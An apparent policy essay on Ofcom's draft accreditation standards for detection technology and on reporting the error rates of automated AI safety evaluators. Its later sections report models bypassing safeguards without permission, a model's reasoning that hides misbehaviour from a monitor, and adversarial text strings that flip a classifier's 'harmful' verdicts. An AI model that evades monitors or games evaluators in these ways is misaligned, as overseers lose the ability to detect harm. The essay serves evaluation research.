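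Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can send a Technology Notice to a social media, messaging or search company. The notice can order the company to use accredited technology to find terrorism content that users share publicly, or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content that they share publicly or privately. For CSEA content, it can instead order the company to do its best to develop or obtain technology that meets the standards. A notice to use accredited technology can last up to three years.

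Developers choose whether to apply for accreditation, which only makes a technology eligible for such a notice. Before Ofcom can issue one, it must get a report from a skilled person, warn the company and consider its response. It must also conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, taking into account how common the illegal content is on the service and how the technology might affect free expression and privacy.

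### How a technology passes

Developers answer questions about their technology and submit evidence for each answer. Ofcom, or someone it appoints, gives 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 points if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The questions fall under 16 objectives, which Ofcom groups into four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The assessor then converts the points into scores out of 100.

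| What the assessor scores | Lowest passing score |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 60 |
| Overall | 60 |

The overall requirement has no effect, because a technology must already score at least 60 on each of the four principles and the overall score is a weighted average of those four scores.

A score of 80 for performance metrics means that the developer earned 80% of the points available for evidence about the technology's performance, not that the technology is right 80% of the time. Ofcom made this pass mark higher than the others after the consultation, with users' rights in mind.

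Ofcom also published examples of the questions it might ask, including five about performance metrics:

- How well does the technology perform overall, and how does the developer use the results to decide whether it is suitable for use?
- In which situations does it make more errors, and what does the developer do about them?
- Has the developer studied its performance over a long period?
- How do the characteristics of the input, such as image resolution, affect it?
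- How does the developer measure the technology's confidence in its own outputs and handle uncertain cases?

There are five questions worth up to 5 points each, and a developer needs 20 points to pass. Each question is graded 0, 1 or 5, so the developer needs full marks on at least four. A new product without a long-term study could therefore pass only with full marks on all the other questions.

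Full marks on the first question require independently verified results from large, diverse and representative tests, with false positives broken down by content type and language where relevant. Internal results from limited datasets earn 1 point. Full marks on the second also require independent evaluations, confirming that the developer has reduced its errors. A developer can miss full marks on only one of the two and still pass, so passing would be hard without some outside evaluation.

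Under the scoring rule alone, a developer could pass without giving a false positive rate, which Ofcom calls a mandatory metric. The first question asks for it, but a developer who got no points on that question and full marks on the other four would still score exactly 80. An assessor would presumably reject an application with no false positive rate, and Ofcom may change the questions before the scheme opens.

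### No limit on either error

Suppose one detector wrongly flags 0.1% of legal images, but its developer measured this on a small internal dataset. Another wrongly flags 5%, and an outside laboratory confirmed the figure on a large dataset, with separate results for each type of image. The less accurate detector would get 5 points on the first question, and the more accurate one would get 1.

An assessor could still object to the 5%. The draft requires results that show the technology can detect illegal content, and the developer must have used them to decide that it is suitable for its intended setting. But the developer and the assessor must decide for themselves what error rate is suitable, and two assessors could reasonably disagree. In the consultation, the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in the UK, wanted Ofcom to make sure that accreditors all applied the standards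 consistently if it appointed more than one.

The draft requires every developer to test for the false positive rate, which it defines in the usual way as the share of legal items wrongly flagged. That requirement doesn't name the false negative rate, which would have to come under "other appropriate performance metrics", though the example questions list it among the further evidence that an assessor may expect. A developer has to show that its tool can detect illegal content, but a tool that misses half of that content could still meet this standard.

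False positives deserve emphasis here because they can outnumber correct flags when illegal content is rare. Suppose people share a million images on a service in a day and 100 are illegal. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 10% would flag 90 of the illegal images and about 1,000 legal ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Each mistaken flag could also affect a person. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gave the example of someone wrongly associated with terrorist or child abuse material.

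### Who should do the testing?

In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on whether to only audit developers' evidence or to add independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or an outside assessor would run all technologies of the same type on the same data. Ofcom chose the audit alone, partly because of the cost of testing to itself and to developers. Since accreditation is voluntary, it also worried that cost and complexity would deter developers from applying. A feasibility study published by Ofcom had already identified independent testing as the most technically complex part of a possible scheme.

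Developers therefore choose their own test data. One of the draft's objectives requires this data to be comprehensive and representative of the harm. Another is for developers to compare the technology's outputs with expert human judgement where possible, particularly in complex cases. But Ofcom can leave that objective out of the score if a developer had no access to the relevant data and has a valid reason for providing no evidence.

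The NCA suggested that test datasets should have an explicit ratio of benign to illegal content, and that testing different technologies on the same real material could build trust. It also asked who would supply such material, check it and store it legally. Videntifier, a company that responded to the consultation, suggested that developers of hash-matching technology should either have to report results on specific industry databases or be given a standard test database.

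The false positive rate doesn't depend on that ratio, so requiring developers to submit it removes much of the need to fix the ratio. But developers can also submit accuracy and precision, which do depend on the ratio.

Ofcom replied that naming the datasets wouldn't help enough, because it couldn't easily tell whether a developer had tested honestly. A developer could process the data before or after the test to make the technology look more accurate. But a developer can do the same with data it chose itself, and Ofcom's scheme accepts those results, so the argument supports independent testing better than it supports the audit.

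The ICO asked for a robust standard and an independent evaluation of the evidence that developers provide, which is less than full independent testing. The audit provides the independent evaluation, since Ofcom or its appointee grades the evidence. But an assessor who reads a test report can't find errors that the test was not designed to reveal.

One respondent gave the example of a classifier built to detect sexual extortion, which might label a request for child abuse images "benign" because such images are outside its scope. If the developer tested it only on extortion, its reported false negative rate would be low, but a company that used it for all CSEA content would miss a great deal. The application form has a question about which offences a technology can detect, so an assessor would at least know about the limitation.

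### Objections about false alarms, rights and cost

Several respondents said that automated detection risks false positives, often because software doesn't account for context. One pointed to mistakes in the shared databases that supply hashes of terrorism content. A hash matcher can work perfectly and still flag a legal image if someone added that image to the database by mistake. A test that uses the same database for its reference labels would count that flag as correct.

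Ofcom answered that developers must report the false positive rate. Before requiring a company to use a technology, Ofcom would consider that rate again, along with errors in a database, and could test the technology on the company's own service.

Ofcom gave similar answers to objections about human rights and encryption. Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society and others wanted accreditation to include a human rights impact assessment. Some respondents thought Ofcom should refuse to accredit anything that would undermine end-to-end encryption, which prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages. Ofcom replied that it can't judge these effects until it knows which service would use the technology and on what content, so it will consider them when it decides whether to issue a notice. X asked for continuous evaluation on its own platform, and Ofcom said accreditation was too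 early for this as well.

Leaving these questions until later is reasonable, because a detector's effects depend on where a company uses it. But it also means that the public learns less from accreditation than the name suggests. Charities that fight child abuse wanted accreditation to become a respected quality mark, like the Kitemark that the British Standards Institution awards to safe products. Ofcom rejected the comparison because accreditation doesn't mean that Ofcom has approved or endorsed a technology.

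Technology companies worried more about the burden of accreditation. Cyacomb, which makes detection software, argued that Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general, so that developers wouldn't have to apply separately for each product that uses it. Ofcom decided to accredit individual products because accreditation is meant to check that each developer has taken steps to make its own technology accurate. Cyacomb also asked how much a product could change before it lost its accreditation. Ofcom will decide that when it sets up the scheme.

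A strict standard could leave Ofcom with no accredited technology, so it couldn't issue notices requiring companies to use any. Ofcom tried to reduce this risk by setting standards no higher than necessary. But it says that if nothing passed, probably no applicant's technology was accurate enough, and being unable to issue notices would be in line with the Act. The same reasoning applies to evaluators used to certify AI models.

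### What an AI regulator could borrow

A regulator of AI models could copy the requirement for independently verified error rates, reported separately by language and type of content, because evaluators' error rates vary with both. The UK questions also cover performance on unfamiliar data, which evaluators will often encounter when a developer releases a new model.

Ofcom first examines the technology in general and can later test it on a particular service. This two-stage design would also be useful for AI regulation. A regulator could accredit an evaluator on general evidence, then require the auditor to have people label some of the tested model's responses, in case the evaluator's error rates differ on that model.

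But emphasizing false positives would be a mistake in an audit that certifies models. A false positive on a social media service can harm the person who posted the content, but one among 10,000 test responses raises the measured harmful rate by only 0.01 percentage points, and a person can usually correct it by reading the flagged response. False negatives allow dangerous models to pass. An auditor needs an upper limit on the false negative rate to calculate an upper limit on the true harmful rate, so a regulator would have to require the false negative rate as well.

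Independent testing should also be easier for AI evaluators. The auditor can run the evaluator on a calibration set that the developer has never seen and record the verdicts directly, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's account of the test. Most of the material is text that an auditor can legally keep, whereas the NCA had to ask who could lawfully store images of child abuse. Some responses, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, would still need tight security. For other subjects, the main cost would be human labels, which the auditor needs anyway.

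The consultation also covered whether a standard should apply to the software or to the whole procedure around it. The NCA suggested that Ofcom might have to assess a company's whole process, because other tools can affect the result. Ofcom kept accreditation focused on individual technologies, although it asks applicants on its form whether people are meant to review all detected content, some of it or none. This approach suits Ofcom because it doesn't yet know who will use the technology. An AI auditor can assess the evaluator and the reviewers together, since it knows who will read the flagged responses and how many they will read.

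### Error reporting in EU law

EU law imposes several duties to report accuracy, but they apply to AI products and content moderation, not to tests of AI models. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must be accurate enough for their purpose, and their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. An evaluator that only labels responses in a test would probably not count as high-risk.

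The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. Google asked Ofcom to align its own scheme with these reports, and Ofcom agreed that developers could use the figures as evidence.

Regulation 2021/1232 let messaging and email companies scan voluntarily for child abuse material despite EU privacy rules. A 2024 amendment extended this temporary measure to 3 April 2026. Companies that used it had to keep errors as low as possible and report the numbers and ratios of false positives for each technology. The regulation does not specify whether the ratio is a share of all harmless messages or of all flags. In the example of a million images, the first would be 0.1% and the second 92%.

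| Rule | Limit on either error | Are the two errors separate? | Who sees the figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK standards (draft) | None | False positive rate mandatory, false negative rate not named | The assessor |
| AI Act, Article 15 | None | Not required | Users of the system, in its instructions |
| Digital Services Act | None | Not required | The public |
| Regulation 2021/1232 | None | False positives only | The public and the authorities |

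Neither the UK draft nor Regulation 2021/1232 requires companies to report how much illegal content their software misses. That figure is hard to get on a real service because people rarely review the content that the software passes. It is easier to estimate in a test of an AI model, where the auditor has every response.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with the tests that an automated evaluator would score. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to evaluating serious risks with high scientific and technical rigour, which includes producing valid and reproducible results. The code sets no maximum error rate for automated evaluators, but an auditor could argue that a test isn't rigorous if nobody has measured how often its evaluator is wrong.

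### A pass rate without an accuracy requirement

TC260-003, a 2024 Chinese technical document that preceded the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, requires companies that offer generative AI services to check their models' answers to at least 1,000 test questions. They must do this by hand, with keywords and with a classifier, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each check. The document lists the risks that the classifier must cover but doesn't specify how accurate it must be.

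Without an accuracy requirement, the classifier check could pass a model that often gives unacceptable answers or fail one that never does. If half of a model's answers were unacceptable, a classifier with the error rates of Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's test would flag only about 9% of all its answers, and the model would pass. A classifier with the HarmBench classifier's error rates would flag about 16% of the answers from a model that never gave an unacceptable one, and that model would fail. The check by hand would catch the first mistake but wouldn't correct the second, because the model has to pass all three checks.

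The company could measure the classifier's errors at very little extra cost by running it on the answers that people had checked by hand. If 100 of 1,000 answers were unacceptable, this would give a rough estimate of the false negative rate and a fairly good estimate of the false positive rate.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar comparison in its voluntary guidance. However, a small sample from a fairly safe model would contain too few harmful outputs to give a useful false negative rate.

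## What an evaluator should report with its verdict

Suppose an auditor tests a model against a limit of 5% harmful responses and reports only "attack success rate 18%, fail" to the regulator. The regulator can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the evaluator raises too many false alarms. At the error rates from Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier would give this result for a model whose true harmful rate was only 2%. The regulator could tell with a few more figures, most of which an auditor who has calibrated the evaluator already has.

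### From the definition to the corrected rate

The report should start with the definition of "harmful" and say who applied it. Without the definition, a reader may mistake a rate of compliance for a rate of useful help, which can be far lower. The report should also give the annotators' expertise and how often their labels matched before they discussed them. If they often disagreed, some of the evaluator's apparent errors are cases that the annotators themselves disputed.

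An evaluator should also report its counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives on the calibration set. Readers can use these to calculate any of the usual measures and to catch mistakes such as Said and Sani's apparent use of the wrong denominator.

Readers also need to know which verdict counts as "positive". Fiedler writes about exam answers, where a positive verdict means "correct". In a safety test, that convention would make "sensitivity" the share of harmless responses that the evaluator passes, or 1 − FPR. An auditor who took it for 1 − FNR would swap the two error rates. With the HarmBench classifier, the Rogan–Gladen correction would then turn a measured rate of 17.6% into about 18% instead of 2%. Checking J wouldn't reveal the mistake, because J is the same either way.

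The false positive and false negative rates each need a confidence interval. If an evaluator catches all ten harmful responses in its calibration set, its measured false negative rate is 0%, but the true rate could be as high as 26%.

An overall error rate can also hide large differences, so the auditor should give separate rates for each tested model, for defended and undefended versions, and for each harm category and language. The panel in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed far more harm in biology than in hacking. Lin and colleagues reported a single average, so readers can't tell whether their defence changed the evaluator's errors. But splitting 600 labels across two versions of a model, seven categories and four languages leaves about 11 in each group. The auditor can instead report each breakdown separately, with counts beside the percentages, and pay for extra labels only in the groups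 that could change the decision.

An auditor who knows the evaluator's false positive and false negative rates can calculate whether it overstates or understates harm at the rate it measured, and by how much. The report should then give the raw rate, the corrected rate and the correction method. A regulator needs the corrected rate to compare with the limit, which applies to true harm, and other testers need the raw rate to repeat the calculation.

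Reproducing the verdicts also requires the evaluator's exact version, its full prompt and the score at which a response counts as harmful, since changing that score alone can change the measured rate of harmful responses.

Finally, an evaluator should report how many responses got no verdict. Failure-First's *Evaluator Calibration Disclosure Standard* includes a sample report on the project's own evaluator, which failed to score 44% of the longer conversations. The project excludes these from its attack success rate and reports how many there were. This is better than dropping them silently, but the exclusions can still make the reported rate very misleading. Suppose 440 of 1,000 responses get no verdict, and 56 of the other 560 are harmful. The rate among scored responses is 10%, but the rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 5.6% to 49.6%.

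### The 18% result in full

Here is the same invented test with every item filled in. Ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Definition | Usable help with the harm requested |
| Labels | Two trained annotators per response, who agreed on 94%; a third settled the rest |
| Evaluator | Exact version and full prompt attached; a score of 0.5 or more counts as harmful |
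| Verdicts on 2,000 responses | 360 harmful, 1,620 harmless, 20 without a verdict |
| Flagged responses | People read all 360; 40 were harmful |
| Unflagged responses | People read a random 400; 2 were harmful |
| Responses without a verdict | People read all 20; 2 were harmful |
| False positive rate | 17% (15% to 18%) |
| False negative rate | 17% (2% to 42%) |
| Raw harmful rate | 18% |
| Corrected harmful rate | 2.5% (1.7% to 3.7%) |
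| Direction of bias | Overstates harm by about 15.5 percentage points |
| Biology | 14 confirmed harmful in 200 responses, or 7% (4% to 12%) |

To get the corrected rate, the auditor adds the 42 harmful responses found among the flagged and unscored ones to about 8 that the evaluator probably missed. The auditor estimates the 8 by scaling up the 2 misses found in 400 unflagged responses to all 1,620.

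The whole interval is below 5%, so the model passes overall. If the limit also applies to each subject separately, the biology result is inconclusive, because its interval runs from 4% to 12%. The regulator would then ask for more biology tests instead of rejecting the model. The one-line version gave the wrong overall verdict and didn't show that biology most needed attention.

The table also has to show how the auditor chose which responses people would read. Without this information, a reader would count 320 false positives and 398 true negatives among those responses and calculate a false positive rate of 45%. The real rate is 17%, because people read every flagged response but only a quarter of the unflagged ones.

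### Three published lists

Fiedler, Gao and Failure-First each recommend what to report about an automated evaluator. None of them asks for the four counts.

| Item | Fiedler | Gao | Failure-First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Both, with intervals | Precision and recall | Accuracy, if available |
| Separate rates for each tested model | Yes | No | No |
| Raw and corrected rates | State which | Both | No |
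| Exact evaluator version | No | Name only | Yes |
| Conflicts of interest | No | No | Yes |
| Test of resistance to manipulation | No | Yes | No |

Gao asks for precision and recall on labelled responses from the same data, then multiplies the raw rate by precision. In the invented test, 11% of the flags were correct, so Gao's method gives 2.0%, close to the corrected 2.5%. The method works there because the precision comes from the test itself. Fiedler asks for error rates and J. An auditor who publishes the four counts and the sampling method doesn't have to choose between the two approaches.

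Failure-First's card mainly covers the evaluator's identity and independence. Its machine-readable template requires the evaluator's name, type and maker, whether anyone has fine-tuned it, whether its version is fixed, and any conflict of interest. The template has no field for accuracy or error rates, so a very inaccurate evaluator could have a complete card. By contrast, Failure-First's *Evaluator as Attack Surface* says calibration data should be mandatory when scores inform regulatory decisions. The template should follow that rule.

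Forms can also contain contradictory entries, as the project's own sample card does. The field for whether the evaluator's maker also produces a tested model is set to "false", but according to the explanation below it, DeepSeek makes both the evaluator and one of the tested models. Software that reads only the field would record no conflict of interest.

Gao also recommends a trained classifier over a general language model. That advice rests on one dataset, and the classifier Gao preferred did much worse at catching harm in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. A regulator shouldn't favour a type of evaluator in advance when it can ask for error rates on the responses being judged. Gao's manipulation test is more useful. It adds harmless text around a harmful response and measures how often the verdict changes, which matters when a developer gains from a lower score.

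Only Fiedler says that testers should weaken their claims when the evaluator's error rates are poor or unstable. A regulator can make this a firm rule by deciding before the test which results will count as inconclusive. The regulator also needs a rule for fields left blank. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, treats every missing field on its cards as a claim that was not made. By that principle, an auditor who omits the false negative rate has not claimed that the evaluator can detect harm.

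### What developers and benchmarks report now

Failure-First surveyed six safety benchmarks, including its own, and found that all six named their evaluator but none met all five of the survey's criteria. Error rates weren't among the criteria, so the survey doesn't show how many benchmarks publish them. Some benchmarks do compare their evaluators' judgments with people's. MLCommons gives both error rates for its jailbreak evaluator, and Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with human ratings. But a regulator can't tell from an overall comparison how the evaluator errs on a newly tested model.

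Developers publish their own safety scores in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes an automatic grader that checks responses for unsafe content and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals for how often the model refused a fixed set of jailbreaks, but doesn't say whether those intervals allow for grading errors. Its sections on jailbreaks and harmful requests give neither the graders' error rates nor their agreement with people. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the card's scores with those in older cards.

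An error rate would also help readers interpret the card's test of misaligned behaviour, such as bypassing a safeguard without permission. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a 53% reduction. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05% of tasks, about 27 flags for each model would be false, and the real reduction would be about 85%.

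The error could also go the other way. The monitor judged misbehaviour from each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If no false alarms remained but the monitor missed half of Astra's misbehaviour and a fifth of Sol's, the real reduction would be only about 25%. OpenAI presents the simulation as one additional signal about internal risk, which is reasonable for a result this uncertain. However, the section gives no error rates for the monitor on these tasks.

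Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gives margins of error for its rates of harmless responses, but these appear to cover only sampling error. Anthropic was more cautious in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 about a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. The score was in the range linked to a risk threshold, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Fiedler recommends weakening claims in this way.

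Cards also need to state who made the evaluator. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that most of that model's card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude. Evidence that evaluators favour models from their own family is mixed, but readers can't judge the risk of bias if a developer doesn't disclose the evaluator's relationship to the model.

### Would error tables help developers hide harm?

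If a published table shows that an evaluator misses a third of harmful responses about biology, a developer could fix only the failures that the evaluator detects. This doesn't require bad intent, because a team that retrains a model until its measured failure rate falls will mostly fix those failures.

Keeping an evaluator's blind spots secret gives only limited protection, because a developer who can run the evaluator can find them by labelling some responses and comparing the labels with its verdicts. Gao used the HarmBench classifier's public weights to find short strings of text that reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct "harmful" verdicts. Secrecy helps more when only the auditor can run the evaluator.

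A sensible compromise is to publish the overall counts, error rates and corrected rate, and give the detailed breakdown to the regulator privately. Illinois already lets companies publish redacted audit reports. The calibration responses should also stay private, because a developer could train on them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends that people who find flaws in AI systems report them through coordinated disclosure, as software security researchers do. Auditors could report an evaluator's blind spots to its maker and other auditors in the same way.

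Private disclosure prevents outside researchers from checking the figures. The regulator could publish the full breakdown once auditors stop using that version of the evaluator. Until then, the best protection is for people to read a random sample of the responses that the evaluator passed, because a developer can't predict which ones they will read.

### Short verdicts and expensive labels

Officials may ignore all this detail and read only the verdict. Failure-First acknowledges that disclosure works only if the people relying on a result can interpret it and reject a poor evaluation, but a busy official may be unable to do either.

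The regulator should therefore require a one-line summary in a fixed format. For the invented test, it could be "Estimated harmful rate 2.5% (95% interval 1.7% to 3.7%), limit 5%: pass overall, biology inconclusive". An official who reads only that line would still make the right decision. The summary should leave out the raw 18%, because people would probably quote it without the correction.

Cost is a serious objection, but the expense is often manageable. If two annotators each read all 780 responses in the invented test, at a minute per response, they would need 26 hours in total, plus time to settle disagreements. That is a small expense for a decision about releasing a major model. The cost would be much higher for a test in many languages or one that needs scarce experts in biological weapons.

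Annotators may also have to read disturbing material, although only 44 of those 780 responses were harmful. Gao told annotators beforehand what they would read and let them stop at any time. An auditor can limit exposure further by labelling fewer responses and accepting a wider interval. If people can't safely label a category, the auditor should report that the evaluator's error rates there are unknown and shouldn't certify the model for that category.

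### Measuring again after a change

Failure-First's experience shows why evaluators have to be calibrated before large-scale use. The project had a small language model label 10,944 results before anyone checked it against human judgement. When 20 of its five-category verdicts were later checked, only 15% were correct. After the project replaced the model and had people review some of the verdicts, the strictly defined success rate for one group of attacks rose from 30% to 65%. But the replacement wrongly flagged 12 of 39 responses to harmless requests.

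The project now proposes fully calibrating each new version of an evaluator before anyone uses it. It would also run the old and new versions on the same responses, report how many verdicts changed, and notify everyone who relied on the old verdicts if the differences were systematic. This comparison needs few human labels because the two versions make the same mistakes wherever they agree, so people only have to read the responses whose verdicts changed. If 120 of 10,000 verdicts change, reading those 120 responses shows how much the numbers of false positives and false negatives have risen or fallen.

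Failure-First also suggests testing the evaluator on reserved labelled responses every month or every 500 verdicts, whichever comes first. A test of 10,000 responses would therefore include 20 checks. If the evaluator's version and settings stay fixed, these checks will mostly reproduce the same verdicts. They can detect an unannounced update to the evaluator, but not a change in the responses it judges.

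When the tested model changes, the auditor needs new human labels, because the old calibration set contains the old model's responses. Developers may update a model every few weeks, and a full study each time would be excessive. The auditor could instead rerun the same prompts after each update and have people read a small sample of both flagged and unflagged responses. Checking the measured rate alone isn't enough, because it can stay the same while false positives fall and misses rise. If people read 100 unflagged responses and find no harm, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of unflagged responses are harmful. That bound may be enough for a minor update, but not for renewing a certificate under a 1% limit.
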